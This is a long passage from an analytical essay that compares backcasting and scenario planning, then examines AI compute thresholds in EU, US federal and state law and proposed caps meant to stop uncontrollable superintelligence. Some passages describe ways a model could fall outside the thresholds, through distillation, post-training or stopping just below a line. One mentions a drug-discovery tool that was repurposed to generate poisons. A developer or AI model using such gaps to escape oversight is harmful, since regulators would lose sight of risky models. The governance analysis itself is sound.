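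Reference class forecasting is an alternative to both methods for estimating timetables and costs. Planners set aside the details of their own project and look at how long similar projects took. Wiese and colleagues cite studies in which this reduced delays and cost overruns on large construction projects, which are much closer to public planning than a student's essay is. However, the method requires comparable past projects. A town planning a reservoir can find plenty of them, but a country planning to take a large industrial economy to net zero has none because no country has done it yet.

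### Evidence on scenarios

The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009), by Robert Lempert and three colleagues at RAND, reviewed 52 publications that evaluate scenario work. It found "little compelling evidence" for the large benefits often claimed for scenarios. Most of the literature proposes methods or describes how a team applied one, and few publications examine whether scenarios led to better decisions.

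Only one of the 52 papers, by Phelps and colleagues (2001), measured the link between using scenarios and an organisation's results. In two British industries, water supply and IT consulting, firms that used scenarios had higher profits and returns on capital. This is a correlation, and the causation could easily run the other way, since a profitable firm can better afford a planning department.

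There is more evidence that people learn something. At a series of workshops in California, a water agency's managers and other participants came to understand the challenges of climate change better and changed their views on how to respond. In another study, people who took part in a scenario project rated their own skills in strategic conversation more highly afterwards. These are real benefits, but they don't guarantee better decisions.

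Scenarios also seem to be weakest at anticipating surprises, even though preparing for them is one of the main reasons to write several futures. In 1999, a commission examined 20 scenario studies of American national security and found that they mostly extended current concerns. Van Notten and colleagues later reviewed 22 scenario studies and found that half included some kind of discontinuity, but none of those based on models did. This is a problem for planners who need a number, because the studies that produce numbers are usually based on models.

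People may also ignore a scenario that describes the right danger. The review cites research in which managers rejected scenarios that described threats they had no workable response to.

Experiments with scenarios have had mixed results. Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf (2013) found that scenario planning helped management students make better strategic decisions. It also weakened the framing effect, in which people choose differently when the same facts are worded as gains instead of losses. This is evidence that scenarios can improve judgement, at least in a classroom.

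Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent two decades scoring experts' political forecasts, found that working through scenarios can also distort judgment. In exercises described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), experts considered several scenarios for a country's future and judged how likely each was. The more detail they considered, the more plausible each scenario seemed, and their probabilities added up to well over 100 percent. The effect was larger among experts who draw on many different ideas, although they did better in ordinary forecasting than experts with a single big theory.

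An inflated probability can change a plan. The town in the earlier example wants a reservoir large enough for nine futures out of ten. Suppose its planners study each of their four scenarios in detail and estimate each probability separately. They give 12 percent to the scenario in which the town grows and the river shrinks, and 35, 40 and 45 percent to the others. Since 12 percent is more than one in ten, the town has to build for 8 million cubic metres. But the four probabilities add up to 132 percent. When they are scaled down to total 100 percent, the 12 percent becomes about 9 percent, and a reservoir of 5 million cubic metres is enough.

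Checking that the probabilities add up to 100 percent removes the contradiction but not necessarily the bias, because a scenario that the team described more vividly may still get too large a share. Leaving probabilities out, as Schwartz might suggest in response, probably wouldn't remove the bias either, since planners who have just spent a day on a vivid disaster are likely to give it too much weight even if nobody asks them for a percentage.

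### American energy use in 2000

In *What Can History Teach Us?*, Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002) compared dozens of 1970s projections of US energy use in 2000 with what happened. The United States used 105 exajoules (about 100 quads) of primary energy that year, at the very bottom of the projected range. Almost every forecaster had considered a figure that low implausible.

Craig and colleagues attribute the overestimates mainly to forecasters not foreseeing how much more efficient the economy would become in response to the oil embargoes of the 1970s. The forecasters were also overconfident. For someone setting a threshold or budget, overconfidence is as serious as overestimating, because a planner who knows that an estimate is uncertain can leave a margin.

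Lovins's path put energy demand at about 95 quads in 2000, 5 percent below the actual figure, while the lowest of the usual official projections, 130 quads, was about 30 percent too high. A small difference in yearly growth accounts for the error in that projection. Energy use grew by about 1.2 percent a year from 75 quads in 1976, and reaching 130 quads would have required 2.3 percent.

In 1962, the Atomic Energy Commission published a forecast that extended the growth in electricity demand and assumed nuclear power would become cheap. Craig and colleagues say its purpose was to sell nuclear plants. After the oil shocks, growth in demand dropped to a few percent a year, the cost of reactors did not fall as predicted, and by the 1980s orders for new ones had stopped. The official path that Lovins criticised needed at least 450 reactors by 2000, but the United States had about 100.

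Lovins's success in predicting total demand is poor evidence for backcasting, because total demand was not the outcome he worked back from. He worked back from an economy running almost wholly on renewable energy by 2025, and fossil fuels still supplied most American energy in that year. His demand figure rested on a judgement that Americans could use energy far more efficiently, which a good forecaster could also have made. The failure to reach his outcome is not evidence against the method either, because the country never took most of the steps he proposed. Selection bias weakens the example further. People still discuss Lovins's article partly because one of its numbers turned out well, and nobody has kept a list of the backcasts from the same years that went wrong.

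Within a month of the first oil embargo in 1973, President Nixon announced Project Independence, a plan to end American oil imports by 1980. Craig and colleagues reproduce the accompanying graph and say that it had little or no analytical basis. Imports were higher in 1980 than in 1973. Nixon had chosen an outcome and a date, as a backcaster does, but had not worked out the conditions and the steps in between.

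The record provides less evidence about driving-force scenarios, because most of the failed projections were single forecasts. Collecting dozens of them would not have protected a planner in the 1970s, since the forecasters largely assumed that growth would continue. Building for the middle of the range would have produced far too much capacity, and even the lowest projection would have left her almost no margin.

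Craig and colleagues argue that a long-range forecast can be useful even if it is wrong, because a warning may lead people to change course. Later interviews suggest that some of these forecasts did influence policy. I find this argument convincing for warnings about climate change or oil imports, but it does not help much when somebody has to put the forecast into a law or a construction plan, because then the number has to be about right.

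### Comparing the methods directly

Researchers have evaluated backcasting less than scenario work. *Advancing participatory backcasting for climate change adaptation planning* (van der Voorn, Quist and colleagues, 2023) compares ten cases from Africa, Europe and North America in which people planned for a changing climate by working back from a desired future. It assesses each case's inputs and setting, process and methods, results, and impact.

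They recommend more advanced models of the systems involved, plans that let people switch paths when conditions change, more participation by marginal groups, and more help for decision-makers in using the results. These recommendations suggest that such projects fall short in those areas. A project can therefore produce a careful vision and a set of steps that nobody acts on, much like the exercises in the scenario literature that never reach a decision.

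The comparison can help a team run a better backcast, but it cannot show that backcasting is better than other methods, because all ten cases used backcasting or a similar approach. Testing that would require some planners to tackle the same problem with a different method.

None of the studies described here tests whether either method improves decisions about a threshold or a budget. The psychologists compared planning forward with planning backward but gave everyone the goal, and the scenario researchers mostly measured learning or satisfaction. The energy record compares numbers with events, but different people produced those numbers for different purposes.

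Researchers could test the two methods directly by inventing a town with a river and thirty years of rainfall and population data. Half of the teams would set the size of its reservoir by backcasting and half by driving-force scenarios. A computer could then simulate the town's future many times, with the old trend continuing in some runs and breaking in others, and calculate the regret of each team's choice. An invented town is better than a real case such as American energy in 1976, because participants may know how the real case turned out. The researchers would have to tell both groups beforehand how bad a water shortage is compared with an idle reservoir. Otherwise the backcasters might choose a different size only because they wanted a different outcome.

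## How were AI compute thresholds set, and how have they aged?

Lawmakers who wanted to regulate advanced AI could not wait for such an experiment. Between 2023 and 2025 they settled on two thresholds for general-purpose models, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, and barely explained either. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn note in *Beyond FLOPs* that European and American regulators chose different thresholds without explaining why. Still, the laws and official guidance show fairly clearly whether each threshold was based on a harm, the largest models of the day, or the number of companies lawmakers wanted to cover.

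### Europe's 10²⁵

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". They must notify the European Commission, test the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against cyberattacks. Under *Article 51*, a model falls into this class if it has "high impact capabilities", and the law presumes it has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

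The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from early 2025, explains that the threshold is there "to capture the most advanced models", and the Commission's later *General FAQ* gives the same explanation. The earlier document also gives examples of the harms in question, such as making chemical or biological weapons easier to develop, but the threshold was not derived from them. The largest model of 2023, Google's Gemini Ultra, took about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, five times the threshold. Only a handful of companies were above the threshold, and training a model of that size cost tens of millions of euros. Lawmakers seem to have welcomed the small number of companies rather than started from it.

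The threshold uses how advanced a model is as a proxy for how dangerous it is, because the most advanced models are poorly understood. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn quote the Commission as saying that the capabilities of models above 10²⁵ "are not yet well enough understood". *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) argues that systemic risk in the Act works more as a stand-in for this uncertainty than as a concrete threshold for intervention. A regulator who does not know at what size models become dangerous has good reason to watch the largest ones, because nobody has much experience with them. However, the group of most advanced models changes every year, while the threshold stays fixed at 10²⁵.

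Under the Act, a company can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite being above the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model that is below it. The Commission can also change the threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object. The consolidated law of 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10²⁵. Amendments that took effect that day postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems but, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains, left the duties for general-purpose models in place.

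The threshold now has greater consequences than it did when lawmakers chose it. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or 15 million euros.

### America's 10²⁶

The main threshold in President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, was 10²⁶ training operations. Developers of models above it had to notify the government, describe how they protected the model, and share the results of "red-teaming", in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The order named several harms, including help for non-experts who want to build biological weapons, but its threshold, like the EU's, was based on the largest models of the time. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo et al.,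 2025) puts 10²⁶ at roughly five times the compute of GPT-4. The US threshold was just above the largest models and the EU's just below, so the US threshold covered no known model when Biden signed the order.

The order's second threshold, 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, was tied more closely to a harm. It was a thousand times lower than the general threshold, presumably because the drafters had a particular danger in mind, but the order contains no calculation that derives the number from that danger. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, are unsure whether a compute threshold makes sense in biology. Specialised biological tools need about a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models, which puts them within reach of many laboratories, and their abilities depend more on the quality of the data. Chemistry has a similar problem.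 Pistillo and colleagues describe how researchers had MegaSyn, a small drug-discovery program, search for poisons instead, and it produced tens of thousands of candidates in less than six hours.

The 10²⁶ figure was provisional, and the Secretary of Commerce was supposed to update it regularly. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before any update. State lawmakers kept the number. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and adds heavier duties for developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. New York's RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025, covers models whose training took both 10²⁶ FLOP and more than $100 million of compute. It also covers models distilled from these, meaning trained on their outputs.

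| Law | Threshold for general-purpose models | Position when lawmakers set it | Provision for change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | A fifth of the largest model of 2023 | The Commission can amend it |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10²⁶ | Above every known model | The Secretary of Commerce had to update it |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Two models already above it in April 2025 | A state department must assess the definition by 1 January 2027 |
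| New York's RAISE Act, as signed | 10²⁶ and over $100 million of compute | As for California | The cost condition moves with the price of compute |

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have let a new state division update the threshold, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. He argued, among other reasons, that small, specialised models can be as dangerous as large ones, or more so. SB 53 still uses a compute threshold, set at 10²⁶. The AI company Anthropic, which supported the law, called the figure "an acceptable starting point".

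Only the dollar conditions in these laws were clearly chosen for how many firms they would cover. New York's $100 million condition probably excluded nobody at first. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate that Gemini Ultra cost between $70 million and $290 million to develop. At that price per operation, a model of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost $140 million to $580 million. Once the price of compute falls by a factor of 1.4 to 5.8, a model of that size will cost $100 million, and any further fall will raise the effective compute threshold. If $100 million buys 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a New York developer can train a model of that size without any duties under the law. Heim and Koessler point out that a fall in the price of compute does not make a given model any safer, so a legislature that raises its threshold for this reason accepts more risk to spare smaller companies.

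### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is nevertheless the best measure for deciding which models regulators should look at first. Developers can estimate it before training starts by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the training time. One A100, an AI chip made by Nvidia, does 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at its rated speed. About 5,300 of them would need ten weeks to reach 10²⁵ operations, and longer in practice, because chips rarely run at full speed. Cloud companies already bill customers for chip-hours, so a regulator can check the figure without learning how the model works.

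Tests of what a model can do measure danger more directly than compute does, but developers cannot run them until they have a model, and the results are harder to trust. Testers can show that a model has an ability but can hardly prove that it lacks one. Slightly rewording a question can change the result, and a company may choose tests on which its model looks harmless. Pistillo and colleagues add that two competent testers may disagree, which is a serious problem if a small difference decides whether a law applies.

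Both papers therefore give compute a narrow role. It determines which models developers must report to the regulator and which they must test, and the test results then determine what safety measures they must take. Heim and Koessler would allow a law to require some precautions based on compute alone, as long as the developer can drop them when tests show they are unnecessary. The European rules largely work this way, since a company can argue that its model should not be in the systemic-risk class.

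Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn object that any FLOP threshold will catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. If the threshold is only a filter, catching a harmless model is tolerable, because it means some testing and paperwork for the company. Missing a dangerous model is worse, because it never gets to the tests, and the Commission's power to designate it helps only if somebody notices it.

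They also worry that developers will stop training just below the threshold and release models with more errors than necessary. Heim and Koessler reply that using less compute generally produces a less capable model, so avoiding the rule this way also reduces the risk. This was a good answer in 2024, when developers had fewer ways to improve a model without a larger training run.

### Raising or lowering the number

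Both papers support compute thresholds only if regulators keep them up to date, but it is not obvious whether that means raising or lowering them. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, as in the backcast from a power-grid attack. But they also let more companies build powerful systems with a given amount of compute, which gives a regulator who wants to spare smaller companies a reason to raise the threshold.

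Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold in light of "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency", so that it reflects the state of the art. More efficient hardware makes large training runs cheaper but does not change what a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP can do, and Heim and Koessler suspect that hardware efficiency was included because of a misunderstanding.

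If the largest training runs grew fourfold each year after 2023 and algorithmic efficiency threefold, the two readings would give thresholds that differ by a factor of about 1,700 by 2026. The Commission would have to raise the threshold to 6.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP to keep it at a fifth of the largest training run, or lower it to 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP to keep it at the same level of capability. The unchanged threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is close to the middle on a logarithmic scale, but nobody seems to have argued for it as a compromise.

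Efficiency gains only set a limit on how fast the threshold might have to fall. Heim and Koessler list other changes that could slow the fall or reverse it. Tests may show that models of a certain size are harmless, or society may get better at defending itself. More criminals may also want to use AI, which would be a reason for caution. Heim and Koessler thought that American officials should review the threshold at least every couple of months. Pistillo and colleagues cite a survey which found that federal agencies were more likely to review their rules if they had a fixed interval for doing so.

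### A forecast of how many models each threshold covers

The number of models above a fixed compute threshold grows over time, and Kumar and Manning (2025) estimated by how much in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They started with the total compute that the world will devote to AI. One forecast had this growing by a factor of 3.4 a year, as chips improved, more were made and a larger share were used for AI. However, training compute for the models in Epoch AI's database of notable models had grown by a factor of 6.3 a year between 2017 and 2023. Kumar and Manning gave the forecast three times as much weight as the historical rate, a weighting they call subjective, and got an annual growth factor of about 4.1.

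They then assumed that developers would spend 40 percent of this computing on training the models they release in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go into running models and doing research.

They next divided the training compute among models of different sizes. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest had used about 90 percent of it, and models ten to a hundred times smaller than the largest had used about 9 percent. The pattern had been similar since 2017, so they assumed it would continue. They also assumed that each year's largest model would use roughly 5 to 50 percent of that year's training compute. In each of 1,000 simulations, their program drew values for the uncertain quantities and added models to each size band until the compute for that band ran out. Then it counted the models above each threshold.

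The table gives their median forecasts, with 90 percent intervals in brackets. The first two columns count all models released by the end of the year. The last column counts only models released that year that are within a factor of ten of the largest so far.

| Year | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
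| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The 165 models and the 15 aren't directly comparable, because the first figure is a running total and the second is yearly. Going by the medians, about 48 new models would pass 10²⁵ in 2028 alone, roughly three times as many as a relative threshold would catch that year. That is still a large difference for an office with a fixed staff, and it would widen each year. The Commission would also have well over a hundred models in a class it describes as the most advanced.

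The last column is flat because Kumar and Manning assumed that the largest model's share of annual training compute follows the same distribution every year. Suppose that share is 16 percent, the middle of the assumed range on a logarithmic scale, and the average model in the top band is 0.4 times as large as the largest. The number of models in the band is then 0.9 ÷ (0.16 × 0.4), or about 14. Total compute does not appear in the calculation, so its growth does not change the count.

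The real figures were less steady. The number of new models within a factor of ten of the largest was 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. For 2024 the simulation gave 31, because the largest model in the database that year, GPT-4o at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, was no bigger than the previous year's largest. When the largest training compute stops rising, other models catch up and a relative threshold covers more of them.

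As a check, Kumar and Manning ran the model for 2020 to 2023, and the actual counts fell within every interval. This is limited support, since they had fitted the model to data that included those years. The model also estimated that there were 23 AI models above 10²⁵ at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI counted 24. This is a slightly better test, because Kumar and Manning used the 2024 data only to fix the size of the largest model. By mid-April 2025 the count was 30, including six released in the previous two months. At that pace, the year would have ended with about 55, in the upper part of the forecast interval.

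The number of companies with models above 10²⁵ has probably grown too. In early 2025 the Commission spoke of a handful. In October 2026 it was reviewing answers about safety and security from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). But the Commission did not name the companies, and some may have no model above 10²⁵.

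Kumar and Manning's medians are probably somewhat low, because Epoch AI's database includes only models that are notable for their cost, use, performance or influence. But not every model above a threshold falls under the law. The EU does not regulate models offered only outside it, and it may not count image generators as general-purpose. Companies that modify someone else's model could add to the total. A forecast of models is therefore only a rough guide to how many cases a regulator will have.

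### What a relative threshold gives up

Kumar and Manning describe a possible relative threshold. Every three months the regulator would identify the largest existing model, and for the next three months the rules would apply to any new model at least a tenth that size. This would suit the EU's stated purpose better than a fixed number does, since the Act already defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models.

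Like any threshold tied to the frontier, this one does not correspond to a level of danger. A new model of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP falls outside the rules once somebody has trained one of 5 × 10²⁶, even if nobody has shown that models of its size are harmless. Kumar and Manning accept that the choice of threshold depends on what makes a model risky. Distance from the frontier is a sensible measure if the worry is about abilities that nobody has seen before, but not if it is about a known danger, such as help with a weapon.

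A relative threshold also gives companies less certainty at the planning stage than a fixed one, because whether the rules will apply depends on what competitors do in the meantime. Suppose the largest model was trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and four rivals are training models with 3 × 10²⁶, well above the threshold of 5 × 10²⁵. If the leader then releases a model ten times larger, the threshold rises to 5 × 10²⁶, and all four rivals are free of their duties from the next quarter even though their models have not changed. The regulator would also need to know the size of the leader's model, which many companies do not publish.

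### What training compute no longer measures

Fixed and relative thresholds both depend on larger training runs producing more capable models. In an essay with policy writers from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI argues that this link has weakened. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining accounted for 90 to 99 percent of training compute, and increasing it reliably produced a better model. Since then, developers have added "reasoning training" to the post-training stage.

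This can improve a model a great deal with little compute. OpenAI's o1, at its high setting, scored 77 percent on a test of difficult science questions, compared with 48 percent for GPT-4o, and 95 percent on hard mathematics problems, compared with 50 percent. Epoch AI believes that o1 was built on GPT-4o and that the extra training took less than a tenth of the original pretraining compute. That would have raised the total from 3.8 × 10²⁵ to at most 4.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would not change the model's status under any of the laws above. The comparison is uncertain because OpenAI has not confirmed how it made o1, and some of the improvement came from letting the model think for longer when it answers.

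Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining, arguing that later training usually adds about 1 percent and that companies repeat it too often for anyone to keep measuring it. This advice has aged badly. Epoch AI found that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, so it could soon make up most of the total. A developer that uses 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pretraining and the same again for reasoning training would exceed a 10²⁶ threshold only if both counted. The EU's rule, which counts all compute meant to improve the model before release, has held up better.

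Even a full count of a model's own training compute can miss other compute that contributed to it. In distillation, a small "student" model learns from a large "teacher", and most rules count only the student's training. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of its teacher's abilities with about 3 percent of the compute. New York's RAISE Act explicitly covers distillation, but California's law does not address it. Developers also use compute to produce artificial training data and to run "reward models", which grade another model's answers during training. The EU counts the compute used for artificial data, but Biden's order did not.

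Other gains come after training. A model can do more when it has a web browser, can run its own code or has more time to think. Anthropic's Claude Code, for instance, makes an existing model much better at programming by connecting it to tools and databases. A threshold for training compute cannot measure these gains. Pistillo and colleagues also noted that developers can get an equally capable system from a smaller training run by moving some of their spending from training to use.

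Epoch AI does not conclude that governments should abandon compute thresholds. The most capable models will probably still come from the companies that spend the most on compute, so regulators can use a threshold to identify them. Periodic adjustments to the threshold would be enough if only pretraining algorithms were improving, but the training process itself also keeps changing, and nobody knows how much capability each kind of compute adds. Regulators can therefore still treat a large training run as a reason to look more closely, but they should no longer assume that a model is safe because its training run was small.

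### Thresholds worked back from harm

A backcaster would start from a harm, which none of these laws does. A government using this method would have to decide what risk it will not accept, work out which capability would create that risk, and find how much compute it takes to produce that capability.

Some invented figures show how difficult the first step is. Suppose a government will accept at most a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a successful biological attack. Suppose also that twenty groups a year would attempt one, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without AI. The yearly risk is then about 1 in 5,000, so the government could tolerate a model that makes each group five times more likely to succeed. If only two groups would try, it could tolerate a fiftyfold increase. If 200 would try, the risk is above the limit before anyone uses AI, and no threshold for models can bring it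 below. The guardrail then leaves no room, as climate researchers found when they allowed only 0.1°C of warming per decade.

Nobody knows how many groups would try. Heim and Koessler explain that there is little historical data on the harms of general-purpose AI and that these harms could happen in an enormous number of ways, so analysts have to rely on models and expert judgement and may overlook an important scenario. Citing *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), by Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, they conclude that risk estimates should inform decisions about safety measures but are not yet good enough to determine them.

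Translating a capability into a compute threshold is no easier, because abilities can appear suddenly as compute grows. Early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic until performance jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual progress. Pistillo and colleagues reply that all-or-nothing scores are often the ones that matter, since a sum is either right or wrong. The dispute matters little to a regulator unless someone can measure the gradual progress in advance and predict where it leads.

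AI companies have avoided this last step by setting capability thresholds. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each adopted a policy that specifies which protections a model needs once it reaches a given level of capability. These policies work back from a harm only as far as a capability, so better algorithms cannot make the threshold obsolete. But they depend on the tests, with the weaknesses that make tests a poor first filter. A company also learns that a model has crossed a threshold only after building it.

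It therefore matters how often a company tests. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy required new tests whenever effective compute had grown by a set factor, so tests would become more frequent if growth sped up, without anyone having to forecast it. If the factor were four and effective compute grew twelvefold a year, as it does when training compute grows fourfold and efficiency threefold, a new round of tests would be due about every seven months. At the much faster rate implied by METR's findings at Anthropic, about 112-fold a year, one would be due every three and a half months.

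Heim and Koessler found no agreement on how to measure effective compute. The result depends on which measure of performance a company uses to compare old and new models. A measure based on prediction error rises smoothly and is easy to check, but it gives little information about danger. Scores on practical tasks are more relevant, but they can jump. A company that relied on prediction error might see only a threefold increase in effective compute, and so run no tests, while its model learned to do something dangerous.

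## How can each method set a compute budget?

A compute budget fixes an amount of compute, whereas a company that crosses a testing threshold can continue once it has run the tests. People use the term "compute budget" for three different amounts. A cap limits the compute used in a single training run. An allowance limits the total a company or country may use over a period. A provision is the amount of compute somebody decides to buy or build, as when a university orders chips for the next three years.

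A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP per model still lets a company train a thousand models of that size, while an allowance of 10²⁷ FLOP lets it put the same total into one model. A provision sets no upper limit, so if the university runs short, it can order more chips as long as someone will sell them.

### Caps that work back from superintelligence

Two proposals start from almost the same desired outcome, in which nobody builds artificial superintelligence (AI far better than people at every mental task) before anyone knows how to control it. *A Narrow Path*, which the campaign group ControlAI published in 2024, aims to prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty by MIRI that would prevent it until the safety problems have been solved, possibly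 for decades.

The caps differ by a factor of 1,000. MIRI would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which compares eight proposals for AI agreements, lists a ban at 10²⁷ FLOP under the name of Andrea Miotti, the head of ControlAI. This is presumably the figure from *A Narrow Path*. The only other proposals that specify a cap are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, and one by the physicist Anthony Aguirre. The figures in the last column of the table are calculated on the assumption that the chips run at full speed.

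| Proposal | Bans runs above | Oversees runs above | Oversees chip clusters above | Time for the largest unsupervised cluster to reach the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | 16 H100 chips (1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second) | 2 years |
| Al Ramiah | 10²⁵ FLOP | – | – | – |
| Miotti | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁷ FLOP per second | 317 years |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁸ FLOP per second | 32 years |

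Miotti's proposal also bans clusters faster than 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. The fastest legal cluster would need 10⁸ seconds (a little over three years) to reach the cap of 10²⁷ FLOP. This gives inspectors plenty of time to notice a forbidden run, but it is no reason to think a model trained with slightly less compute than the cap is safe.

Cost estimates allow a rough check of the cap. The introduction to *A Narrow Path* estimates that creating superintelligence would cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, and MIRI estimates that a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $1 million. At that price, $10 billion buys 10²⁸ FLOP, so the cap would be a tenth of the compute for the cheapest superintelligence. That margin is thin, because a threefold yearly gain in efficiency would eliminate it in about two years. It is also poorly supported, because a reader who checked the introduction claim by claim found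 no source for the cost estimate.

If each unit of compute could do three times as much every year, it could do about 3.5 billion times as much after the plan's full 20 years. No fixed cap could stay effective against that, so the plan also has to slow the gains. One of its conditions is that AI systems must not improve other AI systems. Readers objected that watching large data centres does little to stop people from finding better algorithms, and that the condition would be too unpopular to enact. The authors replied to the second objection that the rule was narrow, applying only to systems that a computer finds by mathematical optimization and not to software written by humans. The rule does spare most ordinary software, but, as a reader pointed out, it seems to cover ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system.

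### MIRI's numbers

MIRI limits compute because tests of a model's abilities may come too late, but it has no way to calculate how much compute a superintelligence needs. AI companies predict the performance of their next model from scaling laws, which relate training compute to prediction error. To set a budget with them, a planner would have to translate prediction error into real abilities. The laws also assume that algorithms and data stay the same, but both are improving quickly.

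MIRI therefore starts from existing models that it considers safe in the relevant sense. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model close to the frontier, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. MIRI set its cap of 10²⁴ FLOP below both, partly because it expected algorithms to improve in the one or two years before the treaty took effect. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a run at the cap would after two years match a run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the original algorithms, which is more than either model used. By April 2025, two models had passed 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the cap. Efficiency gains would close that gap in about four years at the threefold rate, or in 20 months at sixteenfold a year, the low end of MIRI's later estimate.

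This is only partly a backcast. The outcome explains why the cap should be low, but the figure comes from starting with today's models and going lower. MIRI calls the cap a gamble, and defends a low one by comparing governments to a driver in fog who knows there is a cliff somewhere ahead. The comparison supports slowing down, but it doesn't help anyone choose between 10²⁴ and 10²³.

The treaty's other figures have more practical origins:

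- The limit for further training of existing models is 10²³ FLOP. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them. Governments cannot stop people from using these models, but they can stop large modifications.
- Monitoring begins at 10²² FLOP, which 16 H100s, AI chips made by Nvidia, reach in about a week. Hobbyists are unlikely to get there by accident, and models of that size have so far seemed harmless.
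- The 16 chips cost about $500,000 together in 2025, and individuals rarely own that many.

The treaty would also ban research into better general-purpose AI, to keep the cap effective. In the formula for a backcast threshold, this is an attempt to hold *a* at 1. Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that without the ban home computers would eventually become dangerous. They also worry about sudden jumps, since the Transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress. And a wholly different way of building AI might need little compute. The argument is sound if the aim is a cap that lasts for decades, but it implies that the cap would not protect people for long without the research ban.

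Someone must also be able to change the number. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have a panel of experts revise it regularly. Under MIRI's treaty, the head of a technical body can change the cap immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both approve it, so either country can restore the old cap even if the body's experts have found it too high.

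One reader objected that politicians would reject a cap so far below existing legal thresholds, since the EU's is 10 times higher and California's 100 times. The same reader thought that lawmakers had chosen those figures for political feasibility instead of safety, and MIRI agreed. Another suggested that planners should begin with what they can enforce. If 10²⁰ FLOP were enough for superintelligence, a single H100 could perform that much computation in little more than a day, and no inspector could prevent it. This objection is harder to answer, because MIRI gave enforcement little weight when it chose the cap and admits that governments probably can't reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 chips. It replies that such a cluster would need two years to reach the cap, and somebody might notice it in that time.

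Scher and colleagues also concede that their plan depends on AI continuing to need large training runs. They saw early signs that this was changing, in models that perform better when they generate longer reasoning, but thought the treaty would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon. They wrote this in 2025, before much of the growth in reasoning training.

### Caps set forward

A planner who does not know how much compute is dangerous can set the cap relative to the current frontier. *Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation* proposes that nobody train models of the next size until researchers have had time to study the present size and build tests for it. This requires no estimate of how much compute a superintelligence needs, but it assumes that the next step won't be fatal, so the steps have to be small. The paper also predicts that companies will start their training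 runs simultaneously whenever the cap rises, and asks whether the rule would push them towards sudden leaps in algorithms instead of larger training runs.

Driving-force scenarios give a different cap for each future. Suppose experts agreed that a model becomes dangerous at an effective compute of 10²⁶ FLOP. MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would still keep models below that threshold after two years if efficiency grew threefold a year, but not if it grew sixteenfold a year. The scenarios show how much efficiency growth the cap has to withstand, but someone still has to estimate the danger threshold separately.

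### How long an allowance lasts

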